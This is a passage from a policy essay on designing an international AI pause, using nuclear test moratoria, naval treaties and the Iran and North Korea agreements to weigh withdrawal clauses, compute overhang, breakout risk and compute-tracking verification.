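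Four months' notice is better suited to that purpose than to giving members time to respond to a rival's withdrawal. In 1961 the United States needed almost eight months to resume atmospheric testing. A cap on training also doesn't stop a country from building data centres before it gives notice, so the country could begin a large training run on the day its obligations ended. Longer notice would help only if the other members used it, and the United States did little with the two years' notice that Japan gave.

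If no outsider could develop advanced AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the naval treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from other agreements. The cases support this only weakly. Japan left the naval treaty through the exit it provided, and North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a determined country may leave even when others reject its right to.

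Carlsmith would prefer safety standards that apply again at each new level of capability, rather than a pause with a single end date. He thinks it misleading to picture one pause after which the "dam breaks" and the race resumes. Within one country, a regulator could approve each step, much as regulators certify aircraft. This is harder between rivals, because the assessors would need to see each side's most valuable algorithms, and either government might suspect them of passing these on.

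In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position, and sees more promise in adjusting the speed as conditions change. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* also favors adjustable measures, partly because of overhang. The reasoning is sound, but it has little historical support, because none of the limits in the table ended through planned increases. The Iran agreement came closest, with limits due to expire on different dates, but it collapsed too early to show whether a gradual release works.

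A pause may instead depend on what rivals do. Lifland would pause as soon as possible, try to negotiate an agreement with China and, if the talks failed, resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. From 1960, the test moratorium rested on a similar condition. Irving concedes that a company that paused conditionally would have to act on ambiguous evidence about whether others were following, and that companies are not used to this. Governments had an easier task in 1961, because a large atmospheric explosion was clear evidence that a rival had resumed testing.

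### Whether a burst would be dangerous in itself

The tests of 1961–62 produced harmful fallout and alarmed other governments, but American analysts concluded that many of the tests changed little militarily. New warships took years to arrive, which gave rivals some time to respond. AI could be different because models can help to develop their successors, whereas one bomb test doesn't speed up the next. A developer can also copy a finished model and put it to use almost immediately. A breakout after an AI pause might therefore not be mild, even if earlier arms breakouts were.

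This feedback would shorten the later stages of development, leaving researchers less time to find faults in one system before using it to build the next. It would not by itself take AI further than it would have gone without a pause, because without one the feedback would have started earlier.

How much harm the extra speed would do depends on how dangerous AI already was. Forethought points out that if uncontrolled progress is already 99 per cent likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster can't make things much worse. But if the risk was only 10 per cent and a shortage of compute would have prevented runaway progress, compute accumulated during a pause could make such progress possible and raise the risk a great deal. So the overhang argument should worry people who think AI is moderately dangerous more than those who think it is almost certainly fatal.

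Carlsmith includes overhang among the possible harms of restraint but worries more that international controls would concentrate power, or that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states. Delay would also leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1 per cent annual chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, waiting would be worthwhile as long as each year cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

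He thinks the first few years of a pause would easily achieve that, but that decades of pausing might not. By the same reasoning, a burst at the end would cancel the benefit only if it added more risk than the pause had removed. The history of bombs and warships doesn't help to estimate either amount.

### Design lessons

The cases strongly support covering preparation as well as the forbidden act. The Soviet Union enlarged its test site during the moratorium, Japan designed the Yamato under the naval limits, and North Korea kept its used fuel, so all three could move faster when the limits ended. The Iran agreement reduced stocks and equipment as well as banning a bomb, and it lengthened Iran's breakout time while it held. An AI agreement could require countries to declare large training runs in advance, as in Daley's example, and to report idle chips and stored training data. There is much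 less evidence that an agreement can restrict designs or algorithms, and none of these managed to do so.

Tracking inputs has fairly strong support. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on AI research needs verified records of compute, even a rule that delays a company's internal use of a new model. Without them, the company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Records would not be enough, since inspectors had monitored North Korea's fuel rods throughout the freeze. The lesson is to limit or remove the stock as well, and for AI that probably means slowing the growth of compute. Governments would also do better to start early, because the spread of hardware, better algorithms and other developments could make AI harder to restrain later (*The Closing Window*, 2026).

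The cases also strongly support keeping a response ready, since early warning led to no timely response to either Japan or North Korea. Daley points out that discovering a forbidden AI training run after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He wants checks during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties the parties agree on in advance.

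It is less clear how much readiness a country should keep, because a reserve of compute that would let it respond to a breakout would also help it break out first. Neither the test moratorium nor the naval treaties solved that problem.
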